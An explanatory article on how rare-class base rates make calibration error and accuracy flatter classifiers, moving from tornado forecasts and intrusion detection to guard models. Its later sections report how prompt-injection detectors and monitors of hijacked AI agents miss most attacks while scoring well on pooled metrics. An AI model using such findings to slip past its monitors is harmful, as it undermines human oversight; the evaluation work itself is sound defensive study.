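# Neural network confidence when one class is rare: why test sets made mostly of benign cases flatter classifiers

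## What does a classifier's confidence claim, and how is the claim checked?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers are built to find something uncommon, such as an attack in network traffic, a tumour in a screening scan, or a harmful request to a chatbot. A classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for harmful content is called a guard model. The cases a classifier looks for make up the rare class, and all other cases make up the benign class. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of cases that belong to the rare class.

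Many of these classifiers are neural networks, which attach a probability to each verdict. Hospitals, security teams and AI companies use those probabilities to pick an alarm threshold, send doubtful cases to a person, or choose one product over another because its probabilities looked trustworthy in a test. But if 99 in 100 test cases are benign, an average over all of them mostly reflects the benign ones, so a classifier can score very well while doing badly on the rare cases that aren't benign.

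### From a raw number to a verdict

The last layer of a network produces a raw number for each input, the logit, which can take any value. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, squeezes the logit *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to 0.5, a logit of 3 to 0.95, and a logit of −3 to 0.05. A network that chooses among many classes produces one logit per class and uses the softmax instead, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, the softmax probability of one class equals the sigmoid of its logit minus the other class's logit. The probability of the rare class is called the *score*.

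The formula does not guarantee that this number is a meaningful probability, since a sigmoid maps any real number, even a shoe size, to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the logits towards values that give the right answers a high probability, but we have to measure how well the resulting scores match observed frequencies.

The classifier flags an input if its score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise passes it as benign. The usual threshold is 0.5, but an operator who is especially worried about misses can set it at 0.1 and accept more false alarms. *Confidence* is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts, so it can differ from the score. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier labels an input that scores 0.97 "rare" with confidence 0.97, and an input that scores 0.03 "benign", also with confidence 0.97.

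### Finley's tornadoes

The simplest check ignores the probabilities and counts right and wrong verdicts. It went wrong in a famous way in 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, Finley had declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

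| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley listed how many forecasts of each kind had come true, but in the paper he measured success by the percentage of all forecasts that were correct, now usually called accuracy. For the pooled table, accuracy is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

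Other ratios of the same four numbers are much less flattering. The *miss rate* is the share of tornadoes that Finley failed to forecast (23 of 51, or 45%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of tornado-free cases in which he forecast one (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). *Precision* is the share of tornado forecasts that came true (28 of 100, or 28%). The miss rate and false alarm rate divide by the number of cases with a given outcome (a column of the table), while precision divides by the number of cases with a given forecast (a row). The false alarm rate is easily confused with the "false alarm ratio", another term meteorologists use. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of meteorologists, defines that ratio as the share of "yes" forecasts that fail. Finley's false alarm ratio is 72%, compared with his false alarm rate of 2.6%.

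Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times. That score of 98.2% is higher than Finley's and requires no knowledge of the weather. Compared with always saying "no tornado", Finley's tornado forecasts gained him 28 right answers and lost him 72. Gilbert said the "serious fallacy" was to assume that tornado and no-tornado forecasts are equally hard, when tornadoes are very rare.

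Finley's forecasts did show skill by a measure that the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed in November 1884, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of tornadoes caught. Finley scores 0.55 − 0.03, or about 0.52, while someone who always says "no tornado" scores exactly 0. According to Murphy, Finley also warned that the roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some tornadoes may have gone unrecorded. If ten were hidden among the 2,680 correct negatives, counting them properly would lower accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.3%, but would raise the miss rate from 45% to 54%. So few wrong labels can change the miss rate this much because only 51 tornadoes were recorded.

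### What calibration means

Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts. A score makes a finer claim, and no single case can refute it: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecaster may still have been right. The claim becomes testable over many days. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses exactly this case. Of all the days with a 70% forecast, about 70% should turn out rainy. A classifier is *calibrated* if the same holds at every score it gives:

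$$P(\text{rare} \mid \text{score} = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

The vertical bar means that calibration is conditional on the score. We check it by gathering the cases that scored *s* and counting how many belonged to the rare class. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore give a district a score of 0.02 on the morning of a tornado, as long as tornadoes follow 2% of the forecasts of 0.02. Calibration also holds only for the population that supplied the cases, because a change in the base rate changes the probability that a case with a given score belongs to the rare class.

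Much of the machine-learning literature tests a related property, whether confidence matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this test in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, whatever the predicted class, 80 should be right. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) compare the definitions in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* and note that the same arithmetic works for all of them. With two classes, though, the definitions can give different results. Imagine 100 inputs that score 0.1, all of them benign, and 100 that score 0.9, of which 80 are attacks. Every verdict has confidence 0.9, and 180 of the 200 verdicts are right, so confidence matches accuracy exactly. Yet both scores are off by 0.1. The benign verdicts should have had higher confidence and the attack verdicts lower,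 but pooling them by confidence cancels the two errors.

### Drawing it and measuring it

Scores seldom repeat exactly, so checking calibration requires grouping nearby scores into bins. A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of the rare class in each bin against the bin's mean score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal where the scores are too high and above it where they are too low.

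The usual bar chart of observed frequency against score can hide miscalibration at low scores, where rare-event detectors put most of their cases. Kängsepp and colleagues show a bar covering scores from 0 to 0.1 whose height, the observed frequency, is 0.08, while the mean score in the bin is only 0.02. Events there are four times as common as the scores imply. A classifier with the same observed frequency and a mean score of 0.08 would be calibrated in that bin, but its bar would look identical. Readers can't tell the two apart unless the chart also marks the mean score. The bars also hide how many cases each bin holds, so careful authors print a histogram beside them.

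*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. For each bin, take the gap between the mean score and the observed frequency, multiply it by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{s}_k - \bar{y}_k\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*, *s̄*ₖ is their mean score, and *ȳ*ₖ is the fraction of them in the rare class. Guo and colleagues used the same formula with confidence in place of the score and accuracy in place of the rare-class fraction.

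Take ten invented messages, four of them attacks. The attacks scored 0.10, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.95. The benign messages scored 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.45 and 0.85. With five bins of equal width, two bins stay empty and the others work out like this:

| Bin | Cases | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.06 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
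| 0.8 to 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.14, but this value depends on how the messages are binned. With all ten in a single bin, the mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.40, so the ECE is 0. With each message in its own bin, the ECE is the average distance between each score and its true label, which is 0.30.

The effect is smaller in a large test than with ten cases, but it doesn't go away. Kängsepp and colleagues report that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, sometimes of equal width and sometimes with equal numbers of cases, with no consensus on either choice. An ECE means little without its binning, and comparing figures from two papers that binned differently is risky. ECE also weights each bin by its share of the cases, so it tends to be low on test sets made mostly of easy benign cases.

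### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. A forecaster in 1884 who gave every district, morning and afternoon, the same tornado probability of 51/2,803, or 1.8%, would have had an ECE of 0, because all the forecasts would fall into one bin and their mean score would equal the observed frequency. Nobody could use these forecasts to decide when to take shelter, because they lack *discrimination*, the ability to rank rare cases above benign ones.

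Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen rare case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. JWGFVR describes the reliability diagram and the ROC curve as companions, because the diagram shows what happened given each forecast and the curve shows what was forecast given each outcome.

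A model can rank patients well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but its risk estimates were too high. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, a health service would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2-2011 and 206 using NICE Framingham. If it chose the model with the higher AUC, it would treat many men whose real risk was below 20%.

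Newer risk models can be miscalibrated too. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for deep vein thrombosis whose AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.84. The neural network was well calibrated, but a random forest overestimated the risk in parts of its range and a support vector machine underestimated it.

Bad calibration is usually the easier of the two faults to repair. If the classifier ranks cases well, a developer can adjust its scores afterwards with a correction fitted on fresh data. No such correction can help the forecaster who says 1.8% every day, because it would still give every day the same probability.

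### Are neural networks calibrated?

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but considerably more confident than their accuracy justified. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small network designed in the 1990s. The researchers linked the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation (the constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). Dividing all the logits by one fitted constant, which they called temperature scaling, reduced the large network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its predicted classes.

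The finding that networks are overconfident no longer holds in general, though people still repeat it as if it did. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models and found several of the newest families both highly accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that more recent image models are underconfident on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038.

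In language models, calibration seems to depend more on the stage of training than on the model's generation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 such evaluations, models trained only to predict text were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, without first reasoning step by step. Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, identify one cause of miscalibration as reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, because it doesn't penalize a model for being confidently wrong. They propose adding a penalty that depends on how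 far the model's repeated answers agree in meaning.

Hekler and colleagues also tested the image models on four medical datasets, a setting where classes are few and often unequal in size. The calibration findings from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of roughly equal size, largely failed to carry over, and this may be the most relevant result for detectors of rare things. On all four datasets, convolutional networks (the older type of design) were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

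## What does a score of 0.9 mean when the thing looked for is rare?

Suppose a developer tests an attack detector on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs and finds it calibrated, so 90% of the inputs that score 0.9 are attacks. A company then installs the detector on traffic in which 1 input in 100 is an attack. The detector still gives 0.9 to the same kinds of input, but now only about 8% of the inputs with that score are attacks.

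The drop occurs because the company's traffic contains far more benign inputs than the test did. Suppose the test contained 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, and 90 of the attacks and 10 of the benign inputs scored 0.9. Then 90% of the inputs with that score were attacks. In the company's traffic, 1,000 attacks arrive among 99,000 benign inputs. At the same rates, 90 attacks and 990 benign inputs score 0.9, so only 8.3% of the inputs with that score are attacks.

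### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule does this calculation for any base rate, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.9 is odds of 9 and 0.5 is odds of 1. Write π for the base rate and *E* for whatever we have learned about an input, such as "it scored 0.9" or "it set off the alarm". For the two classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{rare}\mid E)=\frac{\pi\,P(E\mid\text{rare})}{P(E)},\qquad P(\text{benign}\mid E)=\frac{(1-\pi)\,P(E\mid\text{benign})}{P(E)}$$

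Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P*(*E*) and leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid E)}{P(\text{benign}\mid E)}}_{\text{odds after seeing }E}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}_{\text{base-rate odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid\text{rare})}{P(E\mid\text{benign})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common *E* is among rare cases than among benign ones. In the example, 9% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs score 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds, and turning the resulting odds *o* back into a probability with *o*/(1 + *o*), gives:

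| Base rate | Base-rate odds | Odds after a score of 0.9 | Probability of the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 1/11 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 1/111 | 0.009 |

A score of 0.9 can also be correct at a base rate of 1%, but only with far stronger evidence. The odds must rise from 1/99 to 9, which requires a likelihood ratio of 891. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is 8,991. Anyone reading a score therefore needs to know the base rate for which it was right, which the score alone doesn't show.

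*KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. A neural network looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ECGs recorded while the heart rhythm is normal. It flags 79% of people who have the disorder and 20.5% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 3.85. In the original study, 8.4% of patients had the disorder, and 26% of the flagged patients were true cases. About 0.5% of 50-year-olds in general have it. Among 1,000 of them, the network would flag 4 of the 5 true cases along with 204 people without the disorder, so precision falls to 1.9%.

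### When "99% sure it is benign" says nothing

At a base rate of 1%, a person can be 99% sure that an input is benign without looking at it. If a calibrated classifier processes the input and also gives a 99% probability that it is benign, the odds of the rare class are still 1/99, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The evidence *E* is then equally common in both classes, which is why *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* calls a test with this ratio uninformative.

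When about 1% of inputs are attacks, even slightly lower confidence that an input is benign is a warning. If the classifier is 98% sure that an input is benign, the input has a 2% chance of being an attack, about twice the chance for an input picked at random. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still passes it.

The same 99% is strong evidence if the classifier is calibrated for a base rate of 50%, because the odds of an attack have fallen from 1 to 1/99. At a base rate of 1%, equally strong evidence would lower the probability of an attack to about 1 in 10,000 and raise the confidence to 99.99%. When the rare class is very rare, all the useful differences between benign verdicts are in the last few decimal places. In the heart example, a negative result cuts a 50-year-old's risk by about three-quarters, from 0.5% to 0.13%, but raises confidence that the person is healthy only from 99.5%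 to 99.87%.

### Axelsson's argument

The *base-rate fallacy* is ignoring the base rate when judging what a test result means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the best-known account of it in computer security, starts with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, a result Axelsson found surprising.

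Axelsson then applied the arithmetic to intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs or network traffic for attacks. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 intrusive records in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. If we group the records into events of ten, the site has 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

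One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms. Axelsson assumed that the officer would stop taking them seriously if about half were false. The question is how low the false alarm rate must be to prevent that. The top row of the table and the 2% in the bottom row are Axelsson's results, and the other entries follow from the same formula:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the system catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
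|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

When 1 in 50,000 cases is an intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms for every two intrusions. Catching more intrusions hardly helps. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the share of intrusions caught divided by the false alarm rate. Raising the share caught from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by only 1.4, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth multiplies them by 10. For half of all alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio has to be about 50,000, so even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000, the same as the base rate.

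Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Axelsson put the requirement at less than 1 false alarm per 100,000 benign events. Several published systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best system in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the requirement, but the test used simulated traffic.

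Axelsson also calculated how often the officer can expect an event to be benign when the system raises no alarm. At this base rate, 99.998% of the events passed by a system that never raises an alarm are benign. For a system that catches 70% of intrusions, the figure is 99.9994%. The first system is as useless as the forecaster who always said "no tornado", but its figure is only slightly lower.

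### How much of the argument is certain?

Precision can be calculated exactly from the base rate, miss rate and false alarm rate, but those inputs are much less certain. Axelsson called the assumed probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. The security officer's tolerance for false alarms was also a guess, based on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had done such experiments with security staff.

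The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) argues that attacks on networks aren't rare if we include scanning, in which an outsider tries many addresses in search of a weak one. It cites a day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on which 138 outside machines made about 8 million connection attempts while scanning, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. If we count those attempts as attacks and the successful connections as benign, the base rate is above two-thirds. A system that catches 70% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 benign connections would then be right in more than 99.9% of its alarms.

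Later measurements show how much it matters whether failed attempts count as attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, classified 14.4 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% came from successful attacks, and 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the centre had ordered. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and at least 27% if attempts count as well. Axelsson counted attempts, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison. These figures are shares of alerts, so we can't use them to check whether 2 in 100,000 was a good guess for the traffic as a whole. They also come from a single centre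 with an unusually open network.

Missed attacks also matter, even if false alarms are the limiting factor. In the study, 4 of the 11 successful attacks could not be detected from the network alerts. An operator who raises the threshold to get rid of false alarms will usually miss more attacks.

Better rules do lower the false alarm rate, so *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how security teams suppress false alerts, goes a little too far in saying that Axelsson's arithmetic makes the problem structural rather than a matter of rule quality. Security teams can also raise the base rate before the detector runs. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1% on 1,088 customer-graded alerts. Its detector works on incidents already under investigation, where attacks are presumably far more common than in raw logs, so the figure doesn't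 contradict Axelsson.

Confusion about terms makes published results harder to use. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found intrusion detection papers that confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio (the share of alarms that are false), or even with the miss rate. At Axelsson's base rate, if a paper reports a "false alarm rate of 1%", at most 0.2% of alarms are real if it uses the term as Axelsson did, but 99% are real if it means the ratio. Muhammad (2026), in *Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research*, lists the base-rate fallacy itself among five errors that recur in intrusion detection studies from 2020 to 2024.

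### What changes with the base rate

Adding more benign cases of the same kinds does not change the miss rate or the false alarm rate, because each is calculated within a single class. The likelihood ratio also stays the same, because it compares a share of one class with a share of the other. Precision and calibration change because precision is calculated from all flagged cases, and calibration from all cases with a given score, such as 0.9, and both groups include cases from both classes.

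*Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* reports a likelihood ratio of 26.9 for a positive result on a test for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. In the study sample, where 7.9% of the animals were infected, that ratio implies a precision of about 70%. The researchers calculated a precision of 45.4% for a population with 3% infected and 2.6% for one with 0.1% infected. The share of negative results that were right stayed between 99.9% and 100% in both of those populations, so it would not have revealed the drop in precision.

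All these calculations assume that *only the class shares change* between the test and use. The mix of cases within each class must stay the same, so that *P*(*E* | rare) and *P*(*E* | benign) do too. Attacks must be as hard to spot in use as they were in the test, and benign inputs must look like attacks just as often.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, state this assumption and show how much precision depends on it. They tested detectors that check records of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control of the agent. One detector caught 77% of the attacks and had an AUC of 0.879. About half of the test cases were attacks, which implies a precision of about 80%. Where only 2% of sessions are attacks, the researchers calculated that precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every real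 one.

That 7.6% precision depends on the mix of benign sessions in the test, 27% of which were "hard negatives", benign cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. With the attack rate still at 2%, precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. To predict precision in a new place, an operator therefore needs the local base rate and a false alarm rate measured on the kinds of benign input found there.

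## Why does a test set made mostly of benign cases give a low calibration error?

As attacks become rarer, a detector's precision falls. Its *pooled calibration error*, the ECE over all test cases together, often falls too, which looks like an improvement. An invented detector shows why. It has to find 100 attacks among 9,900 benign inputs, and it gives only two different scores:

| Score | Benign | Attacks | Total | Share of attacks |
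|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,850 | 60 | 9,910 | 0.61% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 44% |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the 90 inputs that score 0.95 and passes the rest. It misses 60% of the attacks, and it passes each of them with 99.8% confidence. Its alarms claim a 95% chance of an attack, but only 44% of them are real. The low score is wrong as well, because attacks are three times as common among the passed inputs as 0.002 implies. Yet the ECE is tiny:

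$$\text{ECE}=\frac{9{,}910}{10{,}000}\,|0.00605-0.002|+\frac{90}{10{,}000}\,|0.444-0.95|=0.0040+0.0046=0.0086$$

For comparison, Guo and colleagues' large image network had an ECE of 0.013 after temperature scaling.

A reliability diagram that bins inputs by confidence looks fine too. The benign verdicts have confidence 0.998 and the alarms 0.95, so with ten bins of equal width all 10,000 inputs fall into the last one. The diagram's single bar has a mean confidence of 99.8% and an accuracy of 98.9%. The ECE is again 0.0086, because both kinds of verdict are overconfident and their errors don't cancel when they share a bin. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can stay low in this situation, where confidences collapse into a narrow range around the model's average accuracy, even though they no longer help anyone set a threshold.

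### How much can missed attacks add?

Multiplying the ECE by the number of cases *N* makes its limits easier to see. The bin sizes cancel, as Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, show for the version that uses confidence. With scores, the result is

$$N\cdot\text{ECE}=\sum_{k}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in k}(y_i-s_i)\Bigr|$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input. A missed attack contributes 1 − *s*ᵢ to its bin's sum, which is at most 1. Let *A*ₖ be the sum for bin *k* without its missed attacks, and *m*ₖ the number of missed attacks in the bin. The absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values, so

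$$\Bigl|A_k+\sum_{\text{missed in }k}(1-s_i)\Bigr|\le |A_k|+m_k$$

Adding up the bins shows that *m* missed attacks raise the ECE by at most *m*/*N*. In the example, the 60 missed attacks add at most 0.006, however confidently the detector labeled them benign. Missing all 100 would add at most 0.01.

More benign traffic lowers this limit. With ten times as many benign inputs of the same kinds, the 60 missed attacks can add at most 0.0006 to the ECE. The ECE falls from 0.0086 to 0.0062, although the detector's output for every attack is unchanged.

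Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proved the *m*/*N* limit and concluded that a detector's pooled error can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the detector is almost certain that the attacks it misses are benign. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) contains an earlier, similar result. If a classifier almost always gives a class too low a score, the calibration error for that class cannot exceed the class's share of the cases. Neither result limits the overall ECE, which can still be large if many benign inputs get high scores.

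### Where the errors go

The calibration error is low partly because the formula weights each bin's gap between score and frequency by the bin's share of the cases. The alarms in the example have a gap of 0.51, but they make up only 0.9% of the cases, so they add just 0.0046 to the error. A single prediction counts for even less. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a wildly wrong prediction may barely change the ECE, because the formula compares averages within bins.

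Errors within a bin can also cancel. The 60 missed attacks add 59.88 to the sum for the low-scoring bin, and the 9,850 benign inputs subtract 19.7, leaving an absolute sum of 40.18. Without the missed attacks, the absolute sum would be 19.7, so they raise the ECE by only 0.002, a third of the bound.

Some of this cancellation is legitimate. A score of 0.002 on each of 9,910 inputs predicts about 20 attacks, so a calibrated detector would miss about 20 attacks there too. But a bin can also combine inputs with different scores that are wrong in opposite directions, a problem that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes.

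Suppose the detector had given a score of 0.05 to 1,000 harmless newsletters and 0.001 to the other 8,910 unflagged inputs, including all 60 missed attacks. Attacks would be nearly seven times as common in the second group as its score implied. But the scores of both groups would add up to about 59 expected attacks, close to the actual 60. If all these inputs shared a bin from 0 to 0.1, they would add only 0.0001 to the ECE. If the newsletters had their own bin, the two groups would add a total of 0.0101.

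In the extreme case, all the scores fall into a single bin. The detector's 10,000 original scores add up to 105.3, and there are 100 attacks, so the ECE would be 0.0005. In practice, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, found imbalanced datasets where a large majority of the scores fell into one bin, so ECE measured little more than the difference between the average score and the base rate.

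Finally, ECE uses absolute gaps, which are small whenever the probabilities are small. Matsubara and colleagues compare a score of 0.49 where the true frequency is 0.50 with a score of 0.0001 where it is 0.01. Both gaps are about 0.01, but the second score is too low by a factor of 100. In the example, the score of 0.002 implies 20 attacks among the passed inputs when there are 60, and this threefold error adds 0.0040 to the ECE. A score of 0.0002 would make the error thirtyfold but would add only 0.0058.

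### Compare the ECE with the base rate

A detector that always outputs 0 puts every case in one bin, where the mean score is 0 and the observed frequency is the base rate. Its ECE therefore equals the base rate, or 0.01 in the example. The invented detector's ECE of 0.0086 is only 14% lower.

A detector that outputs 0.01 for every input does even better. Its ECE is 0, like that of the forecaster who gave every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado. *JUCAL* (2026) and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) both list the low ECE of constant predictions among the metric's faults. Choosing a detector by ECE alone would favor this one, even though it ignores its input.

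When 1% of test cases are attacks, a detector that always answers 0 has an ECE of 0.01, so an ECE of 0.0086 is only slightly better. The same ECE would be impressive if half the test cases were attacks. An ECE well above the base rate is more informative, because missed attacks can't account for all of it, so the detector must be scoring some benign inputs too high.

In *MIRROR* (2026), a classifier that looks for abnormalities in X-rays had an ECE of 0.018, which looked strong. But most of those abnormalities appear in fewer than 5% of images, and for eleven of them the classifier never made a positive prediction at a threshold of 0.5. The paper recommends either comparing pooled calibration scores with those of a classifier that always predicts the prevalence, or not using them as evidence of quality. That constant classifier gets an ECE of 0, so no other classifier can beat it on this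 measure.

### Class-wise ECE does not help

Some researchers report *class-wise ECE*. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines it by taking each class in turn against all the others, computing the ECE of that class's scores, and averaging the results. Each ECE covers every case in the test set, so class-wise ECE does not give separate errors for attacks and benign inputs, although its name suggests that it does.

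With two classes, averaging the ECEs of both classes gives the same value as the ECE of either one. The benign class's score is one minus the attack score, so each gap has the same size and the opposite sign. In the example, both ECEs are 0.0086, and so is their average. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) notes that, for two classes, class-wise calibration is the same as calibration of the positive class's scores.

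The dilution gets worse with many classes. For example, a classifier might sort messages into nine harmless topics and one attack class, which makes up 1% of the messages. It might sort every harmless message correctly with full confidence, but give every attack an attack score of 0 and put it in one of the harmless topics. The ECE of the attack class would then be 0.01. The errors of the topics that wrongly receive the attacks would add up to another 0.01, so the average over all ten classes would be 0.002. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that dividing by the number of classes systematically lowers the average as the number of classes grows.

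Lane describes a variant that gives more weight to classes with a large ECE, by dividing the sum of the squared ECEs by the sum of the ECEs. If all the attacks are in one topic, this undoes the division by ten, but a classifier that misses every attack still gets an error of only 0.01.

### Three prompt-injection detectors

Biswas measured the size of this effect in three publicly released guard models that detect *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system will read. The models were ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The "direct" test set contained standalone prompts. In the two "indirect" sets, the attack was an instruction added to an email or a table. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation ("harmful"), and others changed the system's task, for example by making it translate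 its answer ("hijack").

For each test, Biswas computed the pooled ECE and an attack-only error, the average distance between the score and 1 over the true attacks. The second figure is not a calibration error in the usual sense, since even a calibrated detector would seldom get 0, but it shows how low the attacks scored. For the invented detector it is 0.62. The last column of the table multiplies the attack-only error by the base rate of the test set:

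| Detector | Test set | Attacks | Pooled ECE | Attack-only error | Base rate × attack-only error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Direct | 263 of 662 | 0.302 | 0.766 | 0.304 |
| | Indirect, harmful | 60 of 838 | 0.062 | 0.907 | 0.065 |
| | Indirect, hijack | 150 of 928 | 0.159 | 0.997 | 0.161 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Direct | 263 of 662 | 0.366 | 0.927 | 0.368 |
| | Indirect, harmful | 60 of 838 | 0.066 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
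| | Indirect, hijack | 150 of 928 | 0.159 | 0.995 | 0.161 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Direct | 263 of 662 | 0.238 | 0.588 | 0.234 |
| | Indirect, harmful | 60 of 838 | 0.188 | 0.759 | 0.054 |
| | Indirect, hijack | 150 of 928 | 0.239 | 0.850 | 0.137 |

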